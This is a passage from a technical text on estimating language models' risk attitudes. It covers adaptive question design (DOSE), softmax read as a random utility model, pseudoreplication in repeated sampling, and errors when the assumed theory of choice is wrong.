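DOSE plans only one question ahead, and the best next question is not always part of the best sequence. Chen, Hassani and Krause (2016), in *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests*, explain when this shortcut works. It comes close to the best possible plan if the answers are independent of each other once the quantity of interest is known, but it can do arbitrarily badly if the answers also depend on something hidden. An experimenter who counted only information about r could therefore do badly, because the answers also depend on the noise. DOSE counts information about all its unknowns together, and the answers are independent once those are known, if its model of the chooser is right.

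### How well DOSE performs

Chapman and colleagues first tested DOSE on existing data from 120 students, each of whom had answered 140 questions about gambles. They let DOSE choose the order of the questions and gave it each student's recorded answers. Twenty questions chosen by DOSE were about as informative as 50 in random order. After 20 questions, the DOSE estimates differed from the estimates based on all 140 by an average of 12%, compared with 21–22% for random order.

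They then simulated 10,000 people whose true attitudes they knew. The table shows how well each method recovered risk aversion. With a price list, people choose between one gamble and each of a series of rising sure amounts, and with a lottery menu, they pick one of six gambles.

| Method | Average error | Rank correlation with the true value |
|---|---|---|
| DOSE, 20 questions | 15% | 0.79 |
| DOSE, 10 questions | 21% | 0.66 |
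| Price list | 37% | 0.45 |
| Lottery menu | 35% | 0.28 |

The simulated people followed the same power curve and choice rule that DOSE assumed, which favours DOSE. But the authors report a similar advantage when DOSE selected its questions with the wrong utility curve. The comparison may also make price lists look better than they are, because real people often switch at an eye-catching row, such as the first, last or middle one, and the simulation left this out.

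In 2015, the researchers used DOSE in a paid online survey of 2,000 adults in the United States, and 1,465 of them answered again about six months later. Ten of the questions were about risk. The DOSE estimates of risk aversion were more stable over the six months than those from price lists. People who chose inconsistently had less stable price-list estimates than others, but their DOSE estimates were as stable as everyone else's. The researchers infer that much of the instability in earlier studies came from measurement error rather than changes in attitudes. *Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation (DOSE) for Estimating Economic Preference Parameters* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, 2024) again reports that DOSE was about twice as accurate as established methods in simulations, and that it was faster to administer in the survey.

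*Dynamic Experiments for Estimating Preferences*, by Toubia, Johnson and colleagues, describes a method similar to DOSE. It also picks each question for the information it should add, but it lets the attitude vary continuously, whereas an early version of DOSE allowed ten possible values for each unknown. It also learns the prior from the whole group of respondents. In an online experiment, the method predicted what people would pay for new gambles significantly better than a price-list method that took about as long. The researchers computed every possible sequence of questions in advance, so during the experiment the computer only had to look up the next question.

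### Narrowing bounds instead of updating probabilities

An adaptive procedure can also work without a prior or any assumption about how errors are distributed. *Fast and Simple Adaptive Elicitations*, by Bertani, Diecidue and colleagues, describes one that keeps an upper and a lower bound on the chooser's utility curve and narrows the gap between them. With utility again running from 0 to 1, a chooser who takes a sure 8 tokens over the 20-token gamble shows that 8 tokens have a utility of at least 0.5. Since more tokens are never worse, the same holds for every larger amount.

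The procedure then finds the payoff where the bounds are furthest apart and offers a choice between that payoff for certain and a gamble whose probability of winning is halfway between the bounds. Either answer at least halves the gap at that payoff. The procedure stops when the bounds are less than 0.1 apart everywhere. In a simulation with error-free answers, it recovered the utility curve that Holt and Laury had estimated after ten questions, with an average error of 0.018 on the scale from 0 to 1.

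Bertani and his co-authors tested the procedure on 71 paid subjects in a Paris laboratory. They assumed that utility is linear and measured the probability weighting function, the curve describing how much weight a person gives each stated probability. Running the procedure twice would take 21 questions on average, compared with 25 for bisection. *Fast and Simple Adaptive Elicitations* also reports that, in a separate test on a representative online sample, the procedure predicted new choices better than rival methods did.

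The procedure's weakness is that it assumes error-free answers. A wrong answer can move a bound past the true curve, so that later questions cover the wrong range. Bertani and colleagues tried adding three or five questions at the end to check the final bounds, then picking the curve that conflicted with the fewest answers. In simulations this helped only in some conditions, mainly when errors were frequent and equally likely on every question. In other conditions the check questions introduced new errors, and asking five instead of three added little.

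This makes the procedure better suited to a language model that gives the same answer in every draw than to one whose answers vary. Even with a consistent model, the procedure would treat a habit, such as always picking the first option, as a preference.

### When the respondent is a language model

DOSE and similar methods limit the number of questions because people tire and have to be paid. These constraints matter much less for language models. An experimenter can also ask each question in a fresh session, so that earlier questions and answers cannot influence the model's next answer. In adaptive surveys, people who realise that their answers determine later questions could in theory turn down good offers in the hope of better ones. Chapman and colleagues consider this a minor concern in practice, and fresh sessions rule it out for a model.

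Speed therefore matters less than it does in a survey. *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* (Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal, 2023) proves that even randomly designed questions eventually identify an agent's risk aversion, provided that the true attitude is among the candidates. In the paper's simulations, well-designed questions identified it much faster. They are still useful when each answer requires long reasoning or a complicated task, or when an experimenter wants to repeat the whole measurement for many wordings.

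A fixed set of questions lets anyone compare the raw answers of two AI models. Adaptive questions make such comparisons misleading, because the questions depend on earlier answers. In the US survey, the share of people accepting a gamble with a possible loss appeared to rise again as the gamble became very unfavourable. This happened because DOSE offered very unfavourable gambles only to people who had already accepted other bad ones. The posterior needs no correction for how DOSE picked the questions, as long as the assumed model is right.

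### Questions that test the model

If the assumed model is wrong, an adaptive sequence of questions may never reveal the error. Expected information gain is low when the model gives one answer a probability near 1, so the procedure avoids the questions where an unexpected answer would be the strongest evidence against the model. In the example, it would keep offering amounts near 8 tokens and would be unlikely to offer 3 or 12.

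The available questions can also hide a failure. DOSE used only gambles with 50% odds, which made the arithmetic easy for participants. Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2019) acknowledge in a revised version of their paper that such gambles can't show whether people distort probabilities. No later analysis of the recorded answers, such as fitting a different curve, will show how someone treats a 10% chance.

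Suppose the experimenter offers the chooser in the example either a 10% chance of 20 tokens or 4 tokens for certain. Under the power curve, the gamble is worth 2 tokens for r = 0, 1.12 for r = 0.2 and 0.43 for r = 0.4. With σ = 1, even the risk-neutral chooser would gamble in only 12% of draws, and would gamble ten or more times in 20 independent draws with a probability of about one in 30,000. If a language model gambled that often, the experimenter should reject the model of the chooser rather than look for a better value of r.

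Experimenters should therefore write some test questions before the adaptive sequence starts and leave the answers out when updating the posterior. These questions should include other probabilities, larger stakes and possible losses, and a few with an obvious answer, such as the last row of Holt and Laury's list. The experimenter then compares the answers with the posterior's predictions. Toubia and colleagues and Bertani and colleagues both tested their methods on new choices this way. Chapman and colleagues report that their preferred model fits 88% of the choices in their survey. This is a weaker test because DOSE had selected those questions using the same kind of model.

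Setting aside questions for this purpose need not make the estimate of r less precise. With the 550 answers that Mikaelson and colleagues collected for one gamble, an experimenter could ask ten test questions 20 times each and have 350 answers left. If repeated draws count as independent, using those 350 for questions close to the certainty equivalent would give a credible interval of about 0.18 to 0.22 for a chooser with r = 0.2 and σ = 1. This is slightly narrower than the interval from all 550 answers spread evenly.

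## What does asking a language model the same question again reveal?

The interval of 0.18 to 0.22 at the end of the last section counts every repeated answer as new evidence. How much evidence a repeat adds depends on why the answers vary. When a model must answer with a single letter, all the variation comes from the random draw that picks the next token. Buchanan and Foster prove that this draw has exactly the form of a standard economic model of choice.

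### Softmax as a model of choice

That model, called a random utility model, is the one behind the earlier choice rule, in which the chooser adds a random error to the value of each option and picks the highest total. For a language model, the utility of text token i is its score z_i, and the temperature τ sets the size of the errors:

U_i = z_i + τ × ε_i.

The errors ε_i are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, so each falls below a number x with probability exp(−e^(−x)).

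To find the probability that token i wins, suppose first that its own error equals x. It then beats token j whenever ε_j is below x + (z_i − z_j)/τ. Since the errors are independent, the probabilities of beating each rival multiply. Averaging the product over all possible values of x gives

P(i) = ∫ e^(−x) × exp(−K × e^(−x)) dx, with K = Σ_j exp((z_j − z_i)/τ).

Substituting t = e^(−x) turns this into the integral of exp(−Kt) from zero to infinity, which is 1/K. Multiplying the top and bottom of 1/K by exp(z_i/τ) gives the softmax formula.

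Economists call this the multinomial logit model. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that the word "logit" can be confusing here, because in economics it refers to the formula for the probabilities and in machine learning it refers to the raw scores.

In studies of people, the random error represents everything about the chooser that the researcher cannot observe. When a language model gives a one-letter answer, the error is only sampling noise, and the experimenter controls its size through the temperature τ. Suppose the model's score for gambling minus its score for the sure amount falls by k for each token added to the sure amount. The choice noise σ in the earlier choice rule is then τ/k, so doubling the temperature doubles σ but does not change the certainty equivalent.

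### Reading the scores or sampling them

With an open-weight model, one run through the prompt (a forward pass) is enough to read the scores, and repeating the prompt gives the same scores apart from small rounding differences. For the 20-token gamble, eleven passes would cover the sure amounts from 5 to 15 tokens. If the gamble's score is 0.6 higher than the sure option's at 9 tokens and 0.4 lower at 10, a straight line between the two points puts the certainty equivalent at 9.6 tokens. Sampling the model's answers could only estimate these two differences, which can be read directly from the scores.

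Sampling is an inefficient substitute because it takes many draws to estimate the difference precisely. If the true difference is 1, 50 draws would typically narrow the estimate only to between about 0.4 and 1.6. Getting within 0.1 either way would take about 2,000 draws. Sampling hardly works for large differences, because 50 draws would very probably all give the same letter whether the difference was 6 or 8.

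Asking the same question repeatedly is often the only way to estimate a closed model's choice probabilities. Google's interface gave Buchanan and Foster the probabilities of the first text token for some tests, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's gave them none, so they asked those companies' models each question 20 to 50 times. Estimating one model's risk attitude took 16,000 answers, from 400 pairs of portfolios shown in two orders, with 20 answers per order. The information in an answer is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the first option, so one answer at p = 0.5 gives about as much information as five at p = 0.95.

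A vocabulary may contain several text tokens for the same letter, for instance with and without a space in front, so both methods have to add the tokens' probabilities together. Softmax also gives some probability to tokens that are not valid answers. Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, put about a quarter of its probability on these.

Reading the scores removes the sampling noise, but a posterior for the risk attitude still needs a likelihood. No simple utility formula will fit the scores exactly across hundreds of questions, and Buchanan and Foster treat the remaining differences as a sign of how badly the formula fits. An interval computed from exact scores therefore reflects errors in the assumed formula, and repeated draws would not narrow it.

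### When the scores count as preferences

The proof works for any text a model might produce, because any set of positive probabilities can be written in softmax form. A model completing "The capital of France is" gives "Paris" a higher score than "London". Under the proof that score is also a utility, but nobody would conclude that the model prefers Paris. The result shows how to convert scores into choice probabilities and back, but it is not evidence that a stable preference produced the scores.

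Buchanan and Foster ran six separate tests of whether the scores behave like utilities from one prompt to the next. One checked whether a model that preferred portfolio A to B and B to C also preferred A to C. Across twelve models, 86% to 100% of cases passed. Another test added a third portfolio that was clearly worse than the first two, which should leave the odds between those two unchanged. On an index where 1 means no change and 0.5 means the odds changed by a factor of three, the models scored between 0.12 and 0.92. The ranking of the options was thus fairly stable, but the strength of the preference was not. Swapping the order of the options could also change the scores. These changes are a particular problem for estimates of σ, which depend on how strongly a model prefers one option to another.

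The proof also covers only answers that consist of a single text token. When a model reasons first, the probability that it gambles is an average over every piece of reasoning it might have written:

P(gamble) = Σ P(reasoning) × P(gamble | reasoning).

No single forward pass contains this number. If the model has already written a paragraph concluding that the gamble is better, its scores for the final letter may reflect little beyond that conclusion.

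When a model reasons before answering, lowering the temperature can also reverse its majority choice. Suppose its reasoning can open with any of four words. The first has a probability of 40% and leads to the gamble, while the other three have 20% each and lead to the sure amount. At a temperature of 1, the model takes the sure amount 60% of the time. Near zero, it almost always opens with the first word and so almost always gambles. With one-letter answers, lowering the temperature can never reverse the majority.

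Reasoning tends to make answers more uniform. Buchanan and Foster let four open-weight models explain themselves before choosing, and in all four the scores became more sensitive to differences in utility, though only slightly in one. Estimated risk aversion fell in two models and rose in the other two. Buchanan and Foster limit their claims to the default preference a model has before it reasons.

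In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) tested whether models can vary their answers when told to, by asking for one letter with a stated probability, such as 1/4, and another letter the rest of the time. When they reasoned first, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 picked the more likely letter in all 3,840 of their replies to prompts with unequal probabilities. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning picked the less likely letter 1,450 times when answering immediately, but only 46 times after reasoning. Giving the same answer every time is therefore weak evidence of a strong preference, since these models can do so even when told to vary their answers.

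### All-or-nothing switching

The 20-token test of Mikaelson and colleagues, which draws 50 answers at each of eleven sure amounts, shows the same uniformity in choices about risk. The prompt tells the model to consider internally which option is better for it and then reply with a letter. The researchers set the temperature to 1 but left the current frontier models on their default reasoning settings, so the softmax result does not apply directly to those models' answers.

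People usually switch gradually in such tests, taking the sure amount more often as it rises. Most of the frontier models switched all at once, gambling in every draw up to one amount and taking the sure option in every draw from the next amount up. The table gives results for four models tested with the same gamble and sure amounts, with the tokens going to the model itself.

| Model | Certainty equivalent (tokens) | 95% interval |
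|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.02 to 9.98 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 9.35 to 9.65 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 9.39 to 9.81 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 8.96 to 9.20 |

Oddly, the model with the most uniform answers has the widest interval. GPT-5.6 Sol, from OpenAI, and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, have the same certainty equivalent, but GPT-5.6 Sol's interval is more than three times as wide. Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3-8B have the same figures as GPT-5.6 Sol.

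The likelihood explains why. Suppose a model gambles in all 50 draws at each amount up to 9 and takes the sure option in all 50 at each amount from 10. If its certainty equivalent is 9.5, the probability of this pattern depends on the choice noise:

| Choice noise σ (tokens) | Probability of the whole pattern |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0004 |
| 0.1 | 0.51 |
| 0.05 | 0.995 |

The posterior for σ therefore moves almost entirely below 0.2 tokens. Values much smaller than 0.1 all fit about equally well, so how close to zero the posterior goes depends on the prior. With no noise, the likelihood is flat between 9 and 10, as it was between 7 and 9 in the two-answer example, so the posterior there has the same shape as the prior. If the prior is flat too, the middle 95% of the posterior runs from 9.025 to 9.975. Mikaelson and colleagues got almost the same interval without a prior, because their statistical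 test cannot reject any value inside the gap.

Mixed answers give a more precise estimate of where the model switches. A chooser with a certainty equivalent of 9.5 and σ of 0.3 would gamble about 84% of the time when offered a sure 9 and 16% of the time when offered a sure 10. Those percentages are equally far from 50%, so the certainty equivalent must lie about halfway between 9 and 10. With 50 draws at each amount, its interval would be about 9.34 to 9.66, close to the one for GLM-5.2.

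More draws narrow the 95% interval for a noisy chooser, but not for a chooser without noise, which switches all at once. The next table compares the interval's width for two choosers with a certainty equivalent of 9.5, one with σ = 1 and one without noise.

| Questions from 5 to 15 tokens | Total draws | Width with σ = 1 | Width without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every whole token, 50 draws each | 550 | 0.56 | about 1 |
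| Every whole token, 500 draws each | 5,500 | 0.18 | about 1 |
| Every tenth of a token, 5 draws each | 505 | 0.56 | about 0.1 |

For the chooser without noise, ten times as many draws leave the interval unchanged, while spacing the sure amounts ten times more finely makes it ten times narrower and takes slightly fewer draws. Bisection would be more efficient still, since seven questions would narrow a gap of one token to less than a hundredth of a token. An experimenter who wants to keep to whole tokens could multiply all the payoffs by 100, but the larger stakes might change the model's attitude to risk. In a separate test with dollars, Mikaelson and colleagues used 41 sure amounts, spaced at 2.5% of the gamble's expected value. The same spacing here would be a quarter of a token.

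Access to the scores would also solve the problem for models that answer with one letter. Suppose the gamble scores 12 higher than a sure 9 and 8 lower than a sure 10. Sampled answers will almost always seem to switch suddenly from the gamble to the sure amount. But if the score difference changes evenly between 9 and 10, we can still calculate that the two options score equally at a sure amount of about 9.6.

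### Why 9.5 is the neutral reading

The risk-neutral chooser described earlier always takes the sure 10 when it ties with the gamble, so its fitted curve crosses 50% near the middle of the gap between 9 and 10. That gives a certainty equivalent of about 9.5, which looks like mild risk aversion. If the chooser always gambled at the tie, the same fit would give about 10.5. Only a risk-neutral chooser that splits evenly at the tie gets 10.

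Language models that reason seem rarely to split their choices evenly between equally good options. Foster had models play a game in which one player wins if their choices match and the other wins if they differ. In one version, the payoffs gave the matching player no reason to prefer either action. After reasoning, Gemma 4 chose the action listed first in the prompt in all 1,440 replies, and Qwen3.8 did so in 1,432. In another version, Gemma 4 noted that the theoretical solution was to flip a coin, then wrote "But since I have to pick one," before choosing. Similarly, a model that works out that a sure 10 equals the gamble's expected value could always break the tie by taking the sure 10.

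A reading of 9.5 is therefore compatible with risk neutrality but doesn't prove it, because a chooser that values the gamble at 9.3 tokens would give the same answers. Offering a sure 9.9 tokens would distinguish this chooser from a risk-neutral one, because the risk-neutral chooser would still gamble and the other would take the sure amount. If a model kept gambling as the sure offer approached 10, the posterior for r would shrink towards zero from above, and the apparent risk aversion would disappear.

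### Fifty draws of one prompt

When the model, settings and prompt are fixed, 50 answers sampled in fresh sessions are independent of each other, so they are good evidence of how often the model gives a particular answer to that prompt. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a guide to psychological research on language models, accepts this but warns against treating the answers as if they came from 50 different people, which would make the uncertainty intervals too narrow.

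A risk attitude should show up in a model's answers to more than one question. All 50 draws use the same wording, order of options and numbers, so any effect these have on the model's choice is present in every draw, and repetition cannot average it out. The draws give a precise estimate for this one question but hardly any information about the model's general attitude to risk, just as measuring one person's height 50 times gives hardly any information about the average height in the country.

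In one version of Foster's game with immediate answers, Gemma 4 chose the same action in all 240 replies when the prompt listed that action first, and in none of 240 when the prompt listed it second. An experimenter who used only the first order would have concluded that the model strongly preferred the action, and one who used only the second would have concluded the opposite. More replies would have made both more confident. Pooling all 480 replies gives a share of exactly 50%, which looks like indifference or random choice, although the model's choice never varied on any single prompt.

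Pooling answers from both orders can create false choice noise in a lottery test too. Suppose a model switches between 8 and 9 tokens when the sure amount comes first and between 10 and 11 when the gamble does. The combined answers split evenly at both 9 and 10, so a fitted curve would show a gradual switch even though the switch is sharp in each order. Mikaelson and colleagues avoid this by accounting for the order when they measure how gradual a switch is.

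The ecologist Stuart Hurlbert used the term pseudoreplication for the mistake of counting repeated measurements of one thing as measurements of many. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, applies the term to AI testing and cites a remedy from Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). The researcher averages the answers to each question, then calculates the uncertainty from the differences between questions. Under that rule, 50 answers to one prompt count as one precisely measured observation.

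Researchers differ in what they count as a separate observation. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) suggests planning a study around the number of distinct prompt conditions. It adds that standard sample-size formulas are far too optimistic when a model's answers hardly vary. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) is stricter and counts a prompt, its paraphrases and every answer sampled from them as one unit. For one of its measurements, counting each answer separately would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold.

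The claim being tested determines what counts as a separate test of a risk attitude. If the claim is that a model values the 20-token gamble at about 9.5 tokens however the question is worded, each wording is a separate test. Testing whether the model is close to risk-neutral in general requires different gambles and different tasks, because ten wordings of one gamble are then repeats of the same test.

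Repeated draws are still useful for measuring choice noise. Fifty identical answers rule out, at the 95% level, a rate of contrary answers above about 6%, while ten rule out only rates above 26%. The 50 draws at each of the eleven sure amounts, 550 answers in all, could also be split across ten wordings with five draws each. The experimenter would learn almost as much about the noise if the wordings agreed, and could also detect whether the answers depend on the wording, which 550 answers to one wording cannot show.

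## What happens if the assumed theory of choice is wrong?

Every credible interval so far depends on the chooser following a power curve with a particular kind of choice noise. Nobody designs language models to do that, so this assumption is probably at least slightly wrong. The posterior still narrows as answers accumulate. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* proves that it settles near the member of the assumed family closest to the truth, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and the assumed probabilities of the answers. Even the closest member may be far from the truth. Economists call this best-fitting value the pseudo-true value.

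### A narrow interval around nothing

Suppose a language model ignores the payoffs and chooses between the two options at random, with equal probability. An experimenter offers it the 20-token gamble against every whole number of sure tokens from 3 to 13, samples 50 answers to each offer, and fixes the choice noise σ at 1 token. The best-fitting certainty equivalent is 8 tokens because 8 is the middle of the range of offers. With a weak prior, the posterior for r centres on 0.24, with a 95% interval of about 0.21 to 0.27. With ten times as many answers, the interval narrows to about 0.23 to 0.25. If the offers had run from 5 to 15 tokens, the same random answers would have made the model look exactly risk-neutral.

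Choice noise can look like risk aversion in Holt and Laury's list too. A person who flips a coin in each of the ten rows picks the safer option five times on average, which corresponds to an r between 0.15 and 0.41.

Estimating σ together with r prevents the extreme error, because σ grows until the answers contain almost no information about r. Milder errors can still occur. For example, if a risk-neutral chooser answers at random 30% of the time and the offers range from 3 to 13 tokens, the best-fitting certainty equivalent is about 9.7 instead of 10. Adding a lapse rate to the likelihood would correct this error, but only because random answers cause it.

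Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, explains that more data can correct a bad prior but not a bad likelihood. The credible interval also stops working as a confidence interval, because it no longer contains even the pseudo-true value at the stated rate. Stray answers make the problem worse, because the penalty for an answer is minus the logarithm of its assumed probability, which grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2025) lists such contamination as a case where the pseudo-true value may not be meaningful.

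Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026), in *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, ask when a decision-maker should act on a pseudo-true value. In the problems they study, a Bayesian's posterior concentrates on that value only under priors that treat the model's errors as negligible, and this result can fail after seemingly small changes to those priors. They propose intervals that widen as the model fits worse, which ordinary credible intervals are not designed to do. For example, with σ fixed, the coin-flipper's interval is exactly as narrow as that of a chooser who follows the assumed rule and values the gamble at 8 tokens.

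### Probability weighting or a bent curve?

A chooser may value every token equally but give a 50% chance less than half the weight of a certainty. In risk-weighted expected utility, which Neth uses to describe Bob, a function w(p) turns each probability into a decision weight. If utility is linear, a probability p of winning X tokens, and otherwise nothing, is worth w(p) × X. Bob pays 10 cents for a coin flip on a dollar because his w(0.5) is 0.1.

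For the same lottery, a power curve with r = 0.2 gives a certainty equivalent of X × p^1.25. A chooser with linear utility and w(p) = p^1.25 therefore values every single-prize lottery identically. An experimenter could vary the prize and the probability across thousands of such lotteries without learning which explanation is right. Lotteries with two non-zero payoffs can separate them:

| Lottery | Expected value | Power curve, r = 0.2 | Linear utility, w(p) = p^1.25 |
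|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of 20, otherwise 0 | 10 | 8.41 | 8.41 |
| 10% chance of 20, otherwise 0 | 2 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| 50% chance of 20, otherwise 10 | 15 | 14.83 | 14.20 |
| 50% chance of 120, otherwise 100 | 110 | 109.91 | 108.41 |

The last lottery is the first with 100 tokens added to both payoffs. Under the weighting explanation, the chooser still gives up 1.59 tokens for certainty, because the odds and the gap between the payoffs have not changed. Under the power curve, the risk premium almost vanishes, because the curve is nearly straight between 100 and 120. If the experimenter offers a sure 109 tokens instead and σ is 1, the power-curve chooser would gamble in about 36 of 50 draws and the weighting chooser in about 18.

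Holt and Laury's list is poor at separating the utility curve from probability weighting because only the probabilities change, not the four payoffs. A chooser with linear utility and w(p) = p^1.25 picks the safer option five times, as would someone with r = 0.2. Drichoutis and Lusk (2012), in *What Can Multiple Price Lists Really Tell Us about Risk Preferences?*, argue that price lists in general are unlikely to provide enough information to identify both the curve and the weighting.

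Some pairs of choices rule out every utility curve at once. In the best-known example, from the economist Maurice Allais, people first choose between a sure $1 million and a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Many take the sure million in the first choice and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second. Under expected utility, with u(0) set to zero, the first choice means that

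u(1) > 0.89 u(1) + 0.10 u(5), and so 0.11 u(1) > 0.10 u(5).

The second choice means that 0.10 u(5) > 0.11 u(1), which contradicts the first. No utility curve can satisfy both, but Bob can make both choices if his decision weights follow p^3.32, which gives a 50% chance a weight of 0.1. He then values the first lottery at about $969,000, so he takes the sure $1 million. He values the 11% chance of $1 million at about $650 and the 10% chance of $5 million at about $2,400, so he takes the chance of $5 million.

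People's risk attitudes may differ mostly because they weight probabilities differently. Richard (2022), in *The nature of heterogeneity in risk attitudes*, analysed 70 choices from each of 139 people at a Moldovan university, for stakes of up to a week's salary. His Bayesian model predicted choices just as well when he gave everyone the same utility curve, but much worse when he gave everyone the same weighting function. If language models differ in the same way, ranking them by r would amount to ranking them by how they treat probabilities, and the ranking could change with the odds in the questions.

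### Caution or lack of use?

Suppose that an AI agent spends tokens on computing time and needs ten to finish its task. Each of the ten is equally useful, and any more are useless. The agent then values a 50% chance of 20 tokens the same as 5 tokens for certain, and a power curve fitted to that valuation gives r = 0.5. But the agent would also value a 50% chance of 200 tokens at 5, where the fitted curve predicts 50, and a 50% chance of 10 tokens at 5, where the curve predicts 2.5.

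A more flexible curve, such as the Gaussian process described earlier, would fit all three answers, but its bend would not show why the agent turns down gambles. The experimenter could test this without risk by measuring, for example, how much of another resource the agent will give up for an eleventh token. The experimenter could also make every token equally useful, for instance by stating in the question that each one completes another equal part of a long task. If the caution then disappears, it came from the agent having no use for the extra tokens.

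### When more caution predicts more gambling

The choice rule can also be wrong, notably the common one that compares the options' expected utilities instead of their certainty equivalents. *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2018) shows that under this rule, the predicted probability of gambling can rise as risk aversion increases. One of its examples compares a sure $5 with a gamble that pays $60 with probability 0.1 and $1 otherwise. A chooser with r = 0.19 is indifferent, and anyone more risk-averse should prefer the $5. The table compares the common rule, with utility differences entered directly, and the rule based on certainty equivalents, with σ set to $1.

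| r | Utility of the gamble minus utility of $5 | Chance of gambling, usual rule | Certainty equivalent | Chance of gambling, certainty-equivalent rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.90 | 87% | $6.90 | 87% |
| 0.4 | −0.93 | 28% | $3.35 | 16% |
| 0.75 | −1.27 | 22% | $1.93 | 4% |
| 1 | −1.20 | 23% | $1.51 | 3% |
| 2 | −0.70 | 33% | $1.11 | 2% |
| 5 | −0.22 | 44% | $1.03 | 2% |

As r rises above 0.75, the differences between utilities shrink towards zero, and the usual rule predicts a nearly even choice when utilities are nearly equal. With r = 5, for example, the chooser values the gamble at $1.03, yet the rule predicts that 44% of the time it will choose the gamble over a sure $5. A chooser that gambles in a third of the draws could have an r of either 0.32 or 2, so the likelihood has two peaks. Increasing all the payoffs in proportion makes the problem worse, because the turning point falls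 from 0.75 towards 0.19 and the rule can hardly represent a strongly risk-averse chooser.

Apesteguia and Ballester (2015) compare the usual rule with a random parameter model, which adds the noise to r itself. In the example, this model makes the chance of gambling 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(0.19 − r))), where λ measures precision, so the chance always falls as r rises. In the working-paper version, they estimate an average r of 0.66 for 253 people with the usual rule and 0.75 with the random parameter model. For the most risk-averse participants, the estimates are 1.46 and 1.87.

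Adding noise to certainty equivalents also avoids the problem when one option is a sure amount. But Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, find that the problem can return with a power curve when both options are gambles, as in Holt and Laury's list. They propose adding noise to a risk premium, the amount needed to make the worse option as good as the better one.

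Conte and Hey (2026), in *REDRUM*, defend the usual rule. They argue that the distortion largely disappears if the analyst estimates precision together with r. In the example, multiplying the utility difference by 20 reduces the predicted chance of gambling at r = 5 from 44% to about 1%. The distortion can return if the analyst imposes one error scale on tasks whose utilities differ greatly in size, such as gambles for 20 tokens and gambles for $10,000 in the same test.

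### Ten families of curves and six language models

*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2025) comes closest to applying the full Bayesian method to language models. It tests six small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Two are base models, trained only to continue text, and two are instruction-tuned versions of these, trained further to follow requests. The other two are a model specialised in mathematics and a distilled reasoning model, trained to imitate a larger one that reasons before answering.

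The researchers generated two sets of 10,000 questions, each a choice between two gambles, such as a 60% chance of $500 (otherwise $200) and a 30% chance of $1,000 (otherwise $50). The two gambles had equal expected values in one set and generally different ones in the other. The models answered at a temperature of 0.7. The researchers used the usual choice rule, in which a precision parameter β multiplies the difference in expected utility.

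The researchers considered ten families of utility function, from a straight line to prospect theory, which treats gains and losses differently. Most parameters for the bend had a half-normal prior, the positive half of a bell curve, with a scale of 1, and β had one with a scale of 2. For the power curve, these priors exclude risk seeking, so a posterior above zero there is no evidence of risk aversion. The researchers computed each posterior with six Markov chains of 3,000 draws, after 1,500 tuning steps. They then predicted the models' answers to questions they had held out of the fitting, where guessing would be right about half the time.

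| Model | Best-fitting family | Its accuracy, different expected values | Power curve on the same questions | Best accuracy of any family, equal expected values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Epstein–Zin | 70% | 52% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Epstein–Zin | 94% | 56% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Power curve | 75% | 75% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Power curve | 83% | 83% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-MATH-7B | Epstein–Zin | 74% | 57% | 72% |
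| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Expo-power | 60% | 53% | 56% |

Wang and his co-authors warn that many earlier studies interpreted a fitted curve without checking closely whether it predicted the model's choices. For four of the six models, the power curve did little better than guessing on the questions with different expected values, so its r would mean almost nothing, however narrow the interval. Even the best family correctly predicted only 60% of the distilled reasoning model's choices.

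The 94% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is weaker evidence for a new theory than it looks. Epstein–Zin utility is a formula for choices over time, and for a single lottery it contains a risk parameter α and a discount factor. At the estimated discount factor of 0.999, the formula reduces, apart from small constants, to the certainty equivalent of a power curve, with α in the role of r. The main difference from the power-curve fit is therefore that the noise applies to certainty equivalents instead of utilities. The estimated α is 3.53, with a 94% interval of 3.42 to 3.64, and a chooser with that attitude would value the gamble on $500 or $200 at about $272.

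The power curve probably failed for the reason Apesteguia and Ballester identified. At r = 3.53, the expected utilities of the two gambles in the sample question differ by only about 0.00001. With a β of ordinary size under the prior, the power-curve fit would predict an even choice between them, so it could not represent such a cautious model.

Parts of the results also look unreliable. The two general-purpose Qwen models have the same accuracies, to two decimal places, for six of the seven families in the main comparison, and the same posterior for β, which suggests a copying error. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one family correctly predicted the answers to only 20% of the questions whose options had equal expected values, so reversing every prediction would have been right 80% of the time.

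All six models date from 2024 or early 2025 and are far less capable than those of late 2026, so their attitudes to risk are mainly of historical interest. The lesson about checking the fit still applies.

### Do language models follow expected utility at all?

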